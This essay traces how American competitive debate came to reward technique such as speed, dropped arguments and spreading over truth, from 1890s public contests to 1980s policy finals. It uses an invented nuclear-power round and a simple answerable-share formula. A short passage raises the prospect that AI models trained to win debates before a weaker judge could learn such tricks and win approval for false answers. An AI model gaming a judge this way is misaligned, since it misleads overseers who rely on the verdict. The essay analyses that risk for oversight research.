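# How Competitive Debate Came to Reward Technique over Truth, and What That Suggests for AI Debaters

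## What a debate contest is and what its judge decides

In competitive debate, two sides argue for and against a set statement, called a motion or resolution, under time limits, and a judge names the winner. Schools and universities have run such contests for more than a century. The tournament or a coin toss usually decides which side debaters defend, so students spend much of their time arguing for things they may not believe, before judges who may not believe them either. They learn something from each result about what judges will accept.

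Policy debate, an American format, is one of several. Two teams of two students debate a resolution that stays the same for a season or a whole school year, and they read aloud a great deal of researched evidence. Policy debate has the most elaborate customs of any format, so it is a good example of how a contest works.

### One policy debate, speech by speech

The team that supports the resolution is the affirmative and the team that opposes it is the negative. The National Speech & Debate Association, the largest American school debate organization, requires in its *High School Unified Manual* (2026) that each pair of students debate both sides and that the resolution call for a policy judgment, meaning a decision about what some government or institution ought to do. *The Code of the Debater* (Snider, 2008), a textbook for beginners, gives a typical resolution, that Congress should establish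 an education policy to raise academic achievement in secondary schools. Drafters try to leave enough arguments on both sides for a fair debate.

Each student gives one long speech, called a constructive, and one short speech, called a rebuttal. After every constructive, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes in a cross-examination. College debaters follow the same order with slightly longer speeches, according to the rules of the National Debate Tournament (2026), a college championship.

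| Speech | High school | College |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 min | 9 + 3 min |
| First negative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 min | 9 + 3 min |
| Second affirmative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 min | 9 + 3 min |
| Second negative constructive, then cross-examination | 8 + 3 min | 9 + 3 min |
| First negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min |
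| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min |
| Preparation time, for each team to spend as it likes | 8 min | 10 min |

The affirmative speaks first and last. In exchange, the negative gives two speeches in a row in the middle, which total thirteen minutes in a high school round, and one affirmative student then has five minutes to answer both. Snider advises the two negative speakers to divide the issues between them, so the affirmative student can't expect the speeches to overlap.

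The first affirmative constructive is the only speech that debaters write in full beforehand. It describes a problem, explains why the problem will persist if nobody acts, proposes a plan, and argues that the plan would work. The negative can dispute any of these claims. It can also argue that the plan would cause some new harm (a disadvantage), that a different proposal would be better (a counterplan), or that the plan falls outside the resolution (topicality). By the last two rebuttals, each side has usually given up some of its arguments. The final speakers pick the issues they think they are winning and explain why those matter more than the issues the other team may be winning.

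Debaters present much of their material as cards, which are quoted passages with a short summary line and a citation, named for the note cards that once held them. The National Speech & Debate Association requires debaters to say at least the author's last name and the year, to produce the full citation and the source on request, and to mark which words of the passage they read aloud. They may not alter a text in a way that changes its conclusion (the association's example is deleting a "not") or skip words while claiming to have read them all. A formal accusation stops the round. The accused team loses if the judge upholds the accusation, and the accusing team loses if the judge rejects it.

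Those rules protect the integrity of quotations, but the association leaves debaters to argue over whether the quoted author is right. They can attack a source's credibility in their speeches, and the judge treats the attack like any other argument.

By convention, debaters must raise new issues in the constructives, not the rebuttals. *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, guidance from the American Christian debate league NCFCA, gives the example of a negative team that has argued three disadvantages and then brings up a fourth in rebuttal. New evidence for one of the original three would be allowed. NCFCA justifies the ban partly by the time limits, which it says leave no room for new arguments to be made and answered so late. The National Speech & Debate Association's rules for policy debate contain no such ban, but judges in many places enforce it by custom.

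In parliamentary debate, debaters learn the motion shortly before they speak and quote little or no evidence, so they rely on general knowledge and reasoning. *Judging Debates* (Shuster and Meany, 2004) introduces new judges to a middle school program in which every debate has a different motion and teams get twenty minutes to prepare.

### The flow and the ballot

In a policy debate, the judge and the debaters all take notes called the flow, which has a column for each speech. They write an argument in the column of the speech that introduced it and each reply beside it in the next column, so they can follow a dispute from left to right. A blank next to an argument means the other team never answered it.

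Debaters call this a dropped argument, and many judges treat it as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, an instruction sheet for judges at a school tournament, states that an unanswered argument is "automatically considered true," even if the judge disagrees with it, and that a team that misses its first opportunity to reply cannot make up for it later. The organizers consider this fair because students choose neither the topic nor their side, so pointing out an incorrect argument is the opponents' job. Under their rules, a team that drops an argument loses that argument but not necessarily the debate, and the judge should ignore anything a team leaves out of its final speeches.

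The ballot is the form on which the judge names the winner, usually with a written reason. At the National Debate Tournament, the judge must name either the affirmative or the negative as the sole winner. Draws are not allowed, although both teams can lose if both misuse evidence. A judge in a preliminary round has two hours and 45 minutes from the official starting time to submit a decision, after which a coin toss becomes the permanent result. The rules are much less definite about how to decide. They make misuse of evidence a reason to lose and topicality a "voting issue", meaning that a judge can decide the round on it, but they give no general standard for deciding who won. Judges supply their own standards, which they must publish in advance as a "judge philosophy".

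### How a false claim wins

In an invented round, the resolution is that the United States federal government should substantially expand nuclear power, and the affirmative's plan is loan guarantees for twenty new reactors. The affirmative claims one advantage, that carbon emissions would fall because reactors would replace coal plants. The first negative speaker claims three disadvantages: reactors run over budget, the country has no permanent storage site for spent fuel, and the plan would worsen global warming because a running reactor emits more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than a coal plant does.

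The claim about carbon dioxide is false. A reactor burns nothing. The judge in this round is an engineer and knows it. But the second affirmative speaker gets absorbed in the budget and the spent fuel, and sits down without a word on carbon. The flow ends up like this:

| First negative constructive | Second affirmative constructive | Negative's two middle speeches | First affirmative rebuttal | Second negative rebuttal | Second affirmative rebuttal |
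|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors run over budget | Repeat builds get cheaper | Recent projects did not | Those were first builds | | We won cost |
| No permanent store for spent fuel | Steel and concrete casks hold it safely | | We won waste | | We won waste |
| Reactors emit more carbon than coal | | Dropped, so the plan worsens warming | Reactors burn nothing | Dropped, and it outweighs the rest | Reactors burn nothing |

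The judge now works through the page. The negative has abandoned cost and waste, so neither counts against the plan. On carbon, the judge looks for an answer in the second affirmative constructive, the affirmative's first chance to respond, and finds none. The affirmative gives the correct answer in its next speech, but the judge disregards it because it comes too late. At this step, the judge's own knowledge is excluded from the decision. Even an engineer who knows that reactors do not emit more carbon than coal plants must accept that they do, because the affirmative did not deny it in time. The rest is ordinary reasoning. The plan's only benefit was lower emissions, and the judge must now assume that it raises them, so the negative wins.

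Debaters call this principle "tech over truth", and not every judge accepts it. One judge in *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements on a tournament website, warns that they have no obligation to vote for an argument just because the other side dropped it, and promises to vote for arguments that debaters have explained well and connected to consequences. Even this judge might vote negative in the nuclear round, because the negative did explain the consequence. To vote affirmative, a judge would have to accept the late answer or reject the claim based on outside knowledge.

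To me, the most important part of the example is that a five-second answer in the second affirmative constructive would have defeated the false claim. A false claim is normally at a disadvantage because a good answer to it exists, but that disadvantage disappears when nobody gives the answer.

### What the ballot records

Someone who found the engineer's ballot, marked for the negative, could read it in three ways. It might mean that the motion is false and the country should not expand nuclear power. It might mean that, judging only by what the four students said, the plan looked worse than doing nothing. Or it might mean that the negative team debated better.

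In the invented round, the engineer judged the plan on what the debaters said. The engineer believes that reactors cut emissions and may well favor building them, so the ballot does not reflect a personal view on the motion. Nor is it clearly a verdict on skill, since the affirmative won two of the three disputes and may have spoken better throughout, and a judge who graded the whole performance could reasonably have preferred it. The *General Debate Judge Guide* asks for something close to this when it tells judges to choose the team with the more logical arguments, whether or not it spoke better. The National Debate Tournament scores individual speakers separately, with points, and gives awards to the top twenty. Topicality complicates the judge's decision, since a judge may vote against a plan that everyone in the room thinks excellent because it falls outside the resolution.

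Whichever of these a judge has in mind, the result doesn't measure whether the motion is true. In the elimination rounds of the National Debate Tournament, teams agree on sides or flip a coin, but two teams that have already met must switch sides. If the same team wins both meetings, one ballot upholds the resolution and the other rejects it, though the only change was which team had to defend it.

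Organizers also pick questions about what ought to be done, with good arguments on both sides. Such questions seldom have a known answer, so nobody can work out what share of a season's ballots were correct. A count of affirmative wins would show only whether the topic was balanced. Organizers rarely meant a tournament to settle its topic, so this is not a failure on their part.

Debaters may still win more easily with a true claim than with a false one, because good evidence for a true claim is easier to find and a competent opponent will often expose a false one. The size of this advantage depends on what else helps debaters win.

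### Technique, and competing for a stand-in

Technique here means a way of winning that helps a false or weak claim about as much as a true one. Placing the carbon claim behind two more substantial disadvantages, where a hurried opponent might overlook it, is technique because the same placement would help a true claim just as much. Speaking so fast that the other team runs out of time to answer is also technique. Finding a better study is much less a matter of technique, since better studies tend to exist for true claims. The distinction is not always sharp, because clear organization helps sound and unsound arguments alike, and no teacher would want students to give it up.

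Technique becomes a problem because a judge cannot directly score everything organizers want. The National Speech & Debate Association hopes to foster "communication, collaboration, critical thinking, and creative skills." A judge cannot see critical thinking directly and has to go by something visible, such as whether a team answered its opponents' arguments. That is a sensible stand-in, since a student who can answer everything has usually thought hard about the subject. But debaters compete for ballots, so they read the judges' reasons, keep what won and drop what lost, and coaches pass the lessons on to the next class. With enough practice, some will find ways to meet the standard without the thinking it stood for. For instance, they may make six thin arguments instead of two good ones, expecting the other team to miss one. These tactics are within the rules and spread because they win,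 so debaters can optimize against the stand-in without cheating or even noticing.

Some AI researchers have proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them argue for different answers while a weaker judge, human or machine, picks between them. Like student debaters, models trained to win these debates would be competing for a judge's verdict. If they learn technique as students did, the judge could approve false answers.

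## From public audiences to expert judges, 1890s to 1950s

The first debates between colleges took place in public halls, and the judges had often never debated. By the 1950s the public had mostly stopped coming, and coaches and former debaters judged the contests. Debaters learn from their judges, so the change in who judged them also changed what they learned.

### Debates by contract

Illinois College and Knox College held the first intercollegiate debate in 1881, according to Keenan's *Intercollegiate debate*, a history of the years 1900 to 1930. Until then students had debated mainly within their own colleges, in literary societies that they ran without faculty control. *Competitive Speech and Debate* (Bartanen and Littlefield, 2015) describes how, by the end of the century, the societies' meetings had declined into procedural squabbling and showing off, and the more ambitious members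 went looking for outside opponents. Harvard and Yale made their debate annual in 1892. Four Midwestern universities formed a league in 1896, Wellesley and Vassar held the first debate between women's colleges in 1902, and Howard, Fisk and Atlanta University started a league in 1909.

Colleges arranged many of these meetings by contract, with two of them agreeing to debate a set question before a public audience. Goodnight and Mitchell (2008) mention hundreds of such contracts in *Forensics as Scholarship*. Keenan quotes a speech professor who remembered torchlight processions for returning teams and an armory packed with people in evening clothes. The packed armory was probably not typical, since she also reports that poor attendance was a problem from the start because many listeners found debates academic and confusing.

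In 1927 two students from Emory University toured the South during the great Mississippi flood and beat seven colleges in about two weeks. A team on that schedule debated in a new hall at every stop, probably before new judges, and had little chance to learn what the judges liked.

### Judges who voted their opinions

*(Re)Designing the Debate Tournament for Civic Life* (Rief, 2018) lists several ways colleges decided these debates between the 1880s and the 1920s. Some used a critic judge, usually a debate coach, while others used prominent professionals or citizens, often in panels of three. Some let the whole audience vote, or measured how far its opinion had shifted during the debate. Other debates had no decision at all.

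Some judges voted for what they already believed. *The counterfeit presentment* (Llano) describes a late nineteenth-century debate between Harvard and Princeton on whether parliamentary government was better than the American system. The judges felt a patriotic duty to vote against the team that defended the British model. In another debate, Columbia lost to the University of Chicago because the judges thought Columbia had presented more evidence than any opponent could fairly answer. Policy debaters in later decades won rounds with this tactic.

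Colleges responded by writing rules for judges. The first set, as Llano quotes it, begins by saying that "the merits of the question must not influence the decision." Judges had to weigh the logical order of the argument, the strength of the rebuttal, preparation, form and manner, and to put matter ahead of form if the two conflicted. Llano regards this as the point where contest debate split from civic debate, because judges now had a duty that the rest of the audience did not share.

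The rule was meant to keep teams from losing because the judges disliked their side of the question. But it also separated winning from being right, decades before fast speech became a standard tactic. Judges could mark down a weak argument, but they could not vote against a team because its conclusion was wrong.

### Juror or critic

Between 1915 and 1917, American speech teachers argued over the judge's job in their new journal, the *Quarterly Journal of Public Speaking*. William Hawley Davis, a professor at Bowdoin College, wanted contests to resemble the debates in which citizens decide public questions, with judges using the same standards as those citizens. He wrote that treating debate as a game made it "a monstrous affair." Rief explains that Davis objected to coaches as judges because they rewarded practices that a public audience would find confusing or improper. Davis also thought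 the verdicts of the audience as a whole were unreliable. He proposed a jury chosen from the audience, whose members would reason as the public ought to.

O'Neill's *A Manual of Debate and Oral Discussion* (1920) gave the fullest statement of the opposing view. O'Neill, who taught rhetoric at the University of Wisconsin and by then edited the journal, thought it plainly false that contestants debate to find the truth. He held that they debate to show they are better workmen than their opponents, as potters or chess players do in their own contests, and he saw nothing shameful in admitting it. He then described three ways a judge might vote.

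A judge who votes like a legislator supports the side he agrees with and draws on everything he knows. O'Neill considered such votes worthless in a contest. He argued that students cannot overturn a mature person's opinion in a few minutes, so organizers might as well collect the judges' opinions by mail weeks beforehand.

A judge who casts a juryman's vote sets aside private knowledge, weighs only the evidence the debaters present, and votes negative unless the affirmative has fully proved its case. O'Neill had two main objections. A few short speeches can hardly ever prove a policy to a courtroom standard, so the negative would nearly always win. And the team with the stronger evidence would often be "simply the lucky team," the one whose side happened to have stronger evidence available.

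Evidence tends to favor true claims, so O'Neill's objection about luck was in effect a complaint that being right would help a team too much. That complaint is reasonable in a contest of skill, but anyone using debate to find the right answer would want the team that is right to have that advantage.

O'Neill himself preferred the critic's vote, in which the judge decides which team debated better overall, considering evidence, reasoning, organization, refutation and delivery. He expected this to improve debating over time, because contestants would learn that only good debating could win, and judges could penalize whatever was "cheap, tricky, superficial, and unworthy." He insisted that the standards be those of good argument in a legislature, a courtroom or a business meeting, not a private code for debaters. He also wanted judges to give reasons and sign their ballots. He thought one competent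 critic, even at $30 in travel expenses, was a better bargain than three distinguished citizens at $10 each.

Davis and O'Neill both wanted contest debate to resemble argument in ordinary public life. O'Neill trusted specialists to keep it that way, but Davis expected them to develop tastes that nobody else shared. O'Neill pointed out that competent critics usually agree, and that unanimous decisions seemed to be growing more common in debates with expert judges. Such agreement doesn't answer Davis's objection, because people with the same training can agree on a bad standard as easily as on a good one.

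A debate at Stanford University on April 2, 1925 used three kinds of judge, each with one vote. Davis, who had recently moved there, chaired it. The teams debated whether to amend the Immigration Act of 1924 to admit Japanese immigrants on the same basis as Europeans. Utah Agricultural College argued for the change, though it defended only a return to an earlier and still restrictive agreement with Japan, and Stanford argued against. One vote came from a debate coach who explained his decision, one from a political scientist who did not, and one from the audience.

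Utah won two to one. The coach preferred Utah's organization, evidence and rebuttal, but gave Stanford credit for delivery and argument. The audience backed Stanford by 64 votes to 44. Rief suggests that the audience may have voted for the anti-Japanese views then common in California. Loyalty to the home team could explain the vote just as well. Either way, results like this made coaches distrust audiences.

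### Complaints about speed in 1918

Critics were complaining about how debaters spoke by 1918, when Charles Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota, published "Delivery in Debate" in the speech teachers' journal. He made many of the complaints that critics still make about debaters who speak quickly and monotonously, without clarity or persuasiveness. The 3NR (2020), a website about policy debate, presents the article as evidence that critics have accused debaters of speaking too fast for more than a century.

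Two years earlier, a teacher at Niagara Falls High School had written in *The Quarterly Journal of Speech* (1916) that formal debate was "a highly technical game" for "the very few," and a poor way to teach speaking to everyone else. So critics thought debate was too fast and too specialized before anyone had recorded a debate tournament. Lindsley's complaint doesn't show that debaters in 1918 spoke at anything like modern speeds, though, because what sounds too fast depends on what the listener is used to. Counts of words per minute come from much later.

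### Tournaments bring in the coaches

Llano, who prefers Davis's model, concludes that O'Neill's came to dominate college debate. In *Metaphors of Game and Education in Debate*, Alford (2018) studies the essays of Davis, O'Neill and a third contributor, Judge Wells, and similarly concludes that college debaters and their teachers came to see debate mainly as a game and only secondarily as education. The change was gradual. As the Stanford experiment shows, colleges were still mixing methods in 1925, and audience voting faded over the following decades.

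Tournaments drove much of the shift from public audiences to expert judges. Rief dates the first recorded tournament to 1923, at Southwestern University. Goodnight and Mitchell trace the format to travel needs during the Great Depression, but given the earlier date, the Depression probably better explains why tournaments spread than why they were invented. A college that could no longer afford a tour could send its team to one place and hold several debates in a single trip. Louden and Atchison's *Milestones* dates the era of intercollegiate debate at Wake Forest from roughly 1897 to 1935, which fits a change in the mid-1930s.

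A tournament runs many debates at once, and no town will supply an audience for each. Every room needs a judge, and the coaches are already there. Rief credits the coach judge with making tournaments possible. Unlike contract debates, tournaments judged by coaches also gave debaters repeated practice before the same small group of people. A team could lose in the morning, change its approach by the afternoon, and meet the same judge again a month later.

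O'Neill won the argument about who should judge, but judges did not keep voting the way he recommended. The engineer in the invented nuclear round acted much more like O'Neill's juryman than like his critic. The critic could have called the carbon claim bad debating and marked the negative down for it. The theories that led judges away from that kind of criticism came later, mostly in the 1970s.

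### West Point and the ballot

Bartanen and Littlefield date the decisive change to the years after the Second World War. Returning soldiers filled the colleges, the Cold War raised the demand for technical training, and debate teachers began to value mastery of an argument over public performance. Debaters who might have satisfied a judge with one well-told example before the war now seemed to need several facts for the same claim, and a judge trained to evaluate them.

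In 1947 the United States Military Academy at West Point invited 29 colleges to an end-of-season championship, which became the National Debate Tournament. Ziegelmueller, in *The National Debate Tournament*, recalls the event from his years as a coach. The hosts first chose teams by asking well-known coaches in each region, then through regional committees, and later through qualifying tournaments. Most competition was still local in the 1940s, so the championship brought together styles that had developed separately. Teams from the South and West aimed more at persuasion than teams from the East and Midwest did, and judges shared fewer standards than they would fifty years later. In 1958 most teams still carried all their evidence in one long file box or a small briefcase.

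Tournament ballots in this period could require judges to score separate items, such as analysis and organization, as well as choose a winner. Steinfatt (1966), in *A Factor Analytic Study of the Evaluation of College Debates*, describes some judges who scored each item and gave the win to the team with more points, and others who chose the winner first and scored afterwards. Tournament directors occasionally had to ask the second group why the losing team had more points, and those judges replied that some items, such as analysis, mattered far more than the rest. Adding up points is close to O'Neill's critic's vote, because every skill counts toward the result. Choosing the winner first lets a judge decide a whole debate on one issue, as happened in the nuclear round.

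Steinfatt also reviews what judges said they cared about. Tournament judges in Giffin's 1959 survey ranked delivery fifth of seven factors, behind case (the team's overall position), evidence, refutation and analysis, and ahead of organization and language. A 1958 thesis by J. E. Roever compared the criteria judges named in a questionnaire with those they wrote on completed ballots, and found correlations above 0.90. Both studies rely on judges' own accounts, so they show what judges thought they should reward, which may not be what swayed them.

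A small experiment from 1964 suggests the same thing. Williams and Webb had twenty experienced judges rate the speakers in one high school debate on 37 qualities. A cluster that included logic, reasoning and supporting material predicted the judges' overall rankings better than the clusters for delivery or voice. The evidence is thin, because the study covered only four speakers in a single debate and had no test of significance, but these judges seem to have wanted good arguments and not just polish. Giffin's list of seven factors does not include whether a team's claims were true, though the closest factor is evidence.

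### Arguing both sides

Tournaments also changed what students had to defend. For a contract debate, a college could prepare one side of a question for one evening. Tournament organizers increasingly had each team argue the affirmative and the negative in an equal number of preliminary rounds, so that no team gained an advantage from its side of the topic. In the 1954–55 season, the national college topic was whether the United States should recognize the Communist government of China, and the military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to have their students argue for recognition.

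Richard Murphy, a speech professor at the University of Illinois, made the general case against having students debate both sides in *The Speech Teacher* in 1957. He argued that debate is public speaking and that a public statement commits the person who makes it. In his view, students should study and discuss a question until they know where they stand, and then defend that position. He objected that asking them to argue the opposite an hour later teaches them to say things in public that they don't believe.

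Nicholas Cripe, a debate director at Butler University, replied in the same journal later that year. He defended the practice specifically in tournaments, and his defense depends on the judge. He argued that everyone knows the schedule decides who argues which side, and the judge is there to assess the debating, so nobody mistakes a speech for a statement of the speaker's beliefs. Other defenders went further and argued that a debater's ethical commitment is to the process of debate. They held that a democracy needs a full hearing for every position, and that a student who argues an unpopular one well serves that process, whatever the student privately thinks.

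Cripe's reply works if the judge votes on the quality of the debating, as O'Neill wanted, and not on the motion. It would have been much weaker for a contract debate before an audience that voted on the motion and could reasonably assume the speakers believed what they said.

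## Fast speech and the dropped argument in policy debate, 1960s to 1980s

Once coaches judged most tournament debates, debaters no longer had to speak at a pace the public could follow. By the late 1960s the best college teams spoke fast and read far more quotations than earlier teams had, and some tried to make more arguments than their opponents had time to answer. Debaters call this spreading, and usually explain the word as a blend of "speed" and "reading".

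### Who started it

Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, thinks nobody really knows who began fast speech in policy debate. People often credit David Seikel and Mike Miller, who debated for the University of Houston in the late 1960s. But Miller denied inventing it and insisted that it was a couple of years older than his team's success, Eckstein reports in Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012). The University of Houston's *Program History* lists the team's second place at the 1969 National Debate Tournament, with the top speaker award going to Seikel that year and to Miller the next.

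Southworth, who competed at the 1969 tournament and later coached at the University of Redlands, recalls watching Houston lose the final to Harvard in *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*. The debate struck him as big, fast and furious. But Houston used no more evidence than its strongest rival, reading 30 quotations to Harvard's 32.

All of these accounts are recollections, and Miller's denial is somewhat credible because he could have claimed the credit. By 1971 a speech journal had published a survey of attitudes to "the spread", so the tactic had a name and was causing arguments within two years of that final. Most likely several teams developed it during the 1960s and Houston became the best-known example.

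### Forty years of final rounds

The best measurements come from the finals of the National Debate Tournament. Southworth compares several of them.

| Final | Quotations read, both teams | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Fewer than 26 | Over 200 |
| 1952 | Fewer than 26 | – |
| 1969 | 62 | – |
| 1973 | About 124 | – |
| 1984 | 192 | – |
| 1990 | About seven times the 1949 figure | 318 |

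The 1973 number is an estimate based on Southworth's remark that each team read twice as many quotations as its counterpart had four years earlier. He says the number doubled again by 1984, but 192 is only about one and a half times 124. The increase is still clear. Two of the rebuttal speeches in the 1984 final, which he judged, contained a total of 26 quotations, more than all four debaters read in the entire 1949 or 1952 final.

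English-speaking adults normally talk at roughly 120 to 150 words a minute, according to Macmillan's *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*. The 1949 finalists were therefore already fast, and the 1990 finalists spoke at more than twice the normal rate.

Between 1949 and 1990 the number of quotations rose about sevenfold, while the speaking rate rose by less than 60 percent. *The National Debate Tournament at fifty* reports that the format hardly changed, so each final contained about an hour of speeches. In 1949 there were more than 450 words of speech for every quotation. At the 1990 speed, with as many quotations as in 1984, there would be about 100. Debaters were speaking faster, but they had also replaced much of their own explanation with other people's words.

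These figures describe one debate a year between two of the country's best teams, so they can't show how fast an average team spoke. The record also gets worse as the speeches get faster. The American Forensic Association, which took over the tournament after West Point stopped hosting it in 1966, published a transcript of each final. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) recounts that the editor of the association's journal gave up after the 1985 final because the speeches had become too difficult to transcribe. An attempt to revive the transcripts in 1988 lasted only a few years because almost nobody could decipher the tapes.

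Eckstein writes that some successful debaters reached 400 words a minute by 2012. That figure is a peak for the fastest speakers, so it doesn't show that finals had become faster since 1990.

### Broad topics, copied evidence and coaches as judges

Ziegelmueller links the rapid growth in evidence to broader topics. In 1958 students debated whether the law should forbid employers to require union membership, and a negative team knew roughly what arguments to expect. A later topic asked whether the federal government should have greater freedom to investigate and prosecute crime. The affirmative could then propose a change to almost any part of police or court procedure, and the negative needed evidence against every possible proposal.

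Debaters also came to dispute a wider range of claims. Hynes, in *Fifty years of the National Debate Tournament*, explains that early finalists argued about problems covered in *The New York Times*, and occasionally in *The Washington Post* or *Time*, and mostly shared the same values. They might disagree about how much harm poverty did in the United States, but hardly anyone disputed that it was a social evil. From the early 1970s, debaters contested such assumptions too.

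Mimeographs and photocopiers allowed one student's research to supply every team at a college. Computer searches later let debaters update their files even during a tournament.

Judges also began reading evidence after the debate. Southworth says that judges did not do this at all when he was a student. By his second year as a judge he was reading several quotations after a round, and by 1975 virtually every judge did it. A debater who expects the judge to read a quotation later has less reason to speak slowly enough for it to be understood. Southworth also noticed that coaches began to favor judges who read evidence on their judge preference forms.

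Those judges were specialists. Southworth's *The Best of 1980s* reports a 1989 survey in which coaches named the decade's best judges and best coaches. Three of the top five judges, Roger Solt of Kentucky, Ken Strange of Dartmouth and Dallas Perkins of Harvard, were also among the top five coaches. They had plenty of practice following fast speech because they coached fast teams for a living.

### How many arguments go unanswered

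Many judges treat a dropped argument as conceded, so a team can win by making more arguments than its opponents can answer.

Suppose the attacking team speaks for T₁ minutes at r₁ words a minute and spends c words on each argument. It makes r₁T₁ / c arguments. The defending team has T₂ minutes, speaks at r₂ words a minute and needs a words for each answer, so it can give r₂T₂ / a answers. Dividing answers by arguments gives the share that the defender can answer:

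answerable share = (r₂T₂ / a) ÷ (r₁T₁ / c) = (r₂ / r₁) × (T₂ / T₁) × (c / a)

If the result is above 1, the defender can answer everything.

In the middle of a high school round, the negative speaks for thirteen minutes and the affirmative has five minutes to reply. This example assumes that an argument and an answer each take 40 words, which is enough for a claim and a short reason.

| Negative's speed | Affirmative's speed | Arguments made | Answers possible | Answerable share |
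|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words a minute | 150 | 49 | 19 | 38% |
| 300 | 150 | 98 | 19 | 19% |
| 150 | 300 | 49 | 38 | 77% |
| 300 | 300 | 98 | 38 | 38% |

When both teams speak at the same speed, the affirmative can answer five thirteenths of what it hears, whatever that speed is. It can answer a much smaller share when only the negative speeds up, so a fast team gains most against a slow one, such as a team of beginners.

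Speed still matters when the teams are equally fast. If both speak at 150 words a minute, the affirmative leaves 30 arguments unanswered, and at 300 it leaves 60. The negative can build its last speech on the most damaging of these. At the faster speed, the judge also has to write down a new argument or answer every eight seconds instead of every sixteen, and will probably miss some.

Time limits explain much of the fast speech and many of the dropped arguments. College debaters used to give ten-minute constructives and five-minute rebuttals, so the first affirmative rebuttal had five minutes to answer fifteen minutes of opposing speech, or 33 percent as much time. The college format later moved one minute from each constructive to each rebuttal, which raised the figure to 40 percent.

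The last term in the formula, c / a, is the number of words needed to make an argument divided by the number needed to answer it. In the invented nuclear round, a debater might add, in about fifteen words, that loan guarantees for twenty reactors would raise interest rates and cause a recession. A proper answer has to explain how small the guarantees are relative to the credit market and why lenders would hardly react, which might take sixty words. If every argument were like this, the affirmative could answer only about 10 percent of them at equal speeds.

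This is also the only term that depends on whether a claim is true, since the speeds and time limits are the same for true and false arguments. A false claim is sometimes quick to answer, as the one about carbon dioxide was. But many false claims take longer to refute than to state, and then being right doesn't help a debater who is short of time. A judge who expects a quotation with every claim reduces the attacker's advantage, because the attacker has to use words on evidence too.

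Defenders can answer more arguments by grouping them, which means giving one answer to several at once. If each answer covers two arguments, the share answered in the equal-speed case rises from 38 to 77 percent, and if each covers three, the affirmative can answer all of them. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose arguments that can't be grouped, such as those about construction costs, spent fuel and carbon dioxide.

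A real round is less extreme than the table suggests, because the negative spends some of its thirteen minutes defending and repeating earlier arguments, and a sensible defender ignores the weakest arguments first. But the defender has to guess which arguments are safe to ignore, and the attacker chooses afterwards which ones to pursue. A director of debate at Georgia State University, advising high school students around 2003, described opponents who present ten separate positions in their first speech and later drop all but the one that received the weakest answer.

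### Why teams did not slow down

The same director compared fast speech to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each gain by adding another animal until the grass is gone. He argued that individual debaters often benefit from speaking as fast as possible, and individual judges get no direct benefit from slowing them down. He did not expect debate to become much slower without a major intervention.

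The figures in the table fit the debater's half of this argument. The negative does better by speeding up whether the affirmative is slow or fast. Doubling its speed cuts the share of its arguments that the affirmative can answer from 38 percent to 19 if the affirmative is slow, and from 77 percent to 38 if it is fast. The affirmative doubles that share by speeding up, whatever the negative's speed. But if both teams speed up, each can answer the same share as before, and the debate is harder for everyone to follow.

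A judge who votes against a team for speaking fast punishes two students for doing what their rivals do, without changing how other teams debate. The director thought the vast majority of judges would refuse to do this. He also thought students who complained about speed mostly sounded whiny and would do better to spend the time answering another argument.

The comparison does not explain why speeds stopped rising. The director remarked that debate was no faster than it had been twenty years earlier, which would put the end of the increase in the early 1980s. If every team gains by being slightly faster than its opponents, speeds should keep rising until they reach a physical limit, such as how fast debaters can speak or judges can take notes. His remark was an experienced coach's impression, not a measurement, but it fits a practice that grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s and then reached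 such a limit. It also suggests that nobody chose the resulting speed because it was good for debate.

### Whether faster teams win

In a 1979 study, researchers hypothesized that debaters would do better at tournaments if they spoke fast, used a lot of evidence and used a lot of jargon, and that these three habits would go together closely. The results supported none of their hypotheses.

This counts against the simple idea that the fastest team wins, but less against the mechanism worked out above. If most teams at a tournament already speak quickly, differences in speed will be small and other skills will decide the results. The formula predicts this too, since equal speeds cancel. To find out whether speed gives an advantage, researchers would need to change one team's speed while holding everything else constant, or study debates between fast and slow teams.

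The failure to find a close link between speed and the amount of evidence read is more surprising, because both had increased over the previous decades. Perhaps some fast debaters used the extra words for their own arguments. Speed and the amount of evidence could also both rise over thirty years without the fastest team in a given season reading the most evidence.

A later study looked at 42 debates at Northwestern University's tournament in February 1983. Judges' scores for analysis, reasoning, evidence, organization, refutation and delivery distinguished winners from losers a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Delivery scores did not differ significantly between winning and losing teams, so these judges were apparently not deciding debates on how well people spoke. But they scored delivery as a whole, not speed, so a fast but clear speaker may have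 received the same mark as a slow and pleasant one.

Neither study shows what happens to a team that refuses to speed up when others do. Coaches' experience suggests that such a team is often at a disadvantage, at least among beginners. The Georgia State director remembered losing a college debate to a very fast team because he failed to answer everything in the second affirmative constructive. He also insisted that speed is rarely the whole reason for a loss. A team that has to answer fifteen major arguments instead of the usual five or six quickly finds out how little it has prepared.

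### How much listeners can follow

*A Correlational Study of Listening Rate* (1979) reports a 1973 experiment in which college-age listeners preferred speech at about 175 words a minute, whether it was read aloud or impromptu. Eckstein, in an essay for Sounding Out!, puts the threshold for passive comprehension at around 210. Most studies that sped up recorded speech, however, found no significant loss of information until the rate passed about 275 words a minute, although listeners became less confident about what they had learned.

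On these figures, an ordinary listener could probably have followed most of the 1949 final, perhaps with some effort. The 1990 final, at 318 words a minute, exceeded all three limits. The experiments with recordings may understate how hard debate is to follow. A lecturer who speaks clearly at a normal pace remains fairly clear when a machine speeds up the tape, but Eckstein describes debaters whose syllables "collide and contort." A lecture audience also doesn't have to write down every claim and match it to a reply.

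Judges and debaters learn to cope with the speed. Eckstein explains that speakers read the summary line of a card in a slower, deeper voice and the quotation faster. A practiced listener writes down the summary and catches phrases from the quotation. Another experiment, with 30 adults, found that people who read aloud faster also preferred to listen to faster speech. Perhaps debaters who speak fast get used to hearing it, but the experiment measured only a correlation and didn't train anyone to speak faster.

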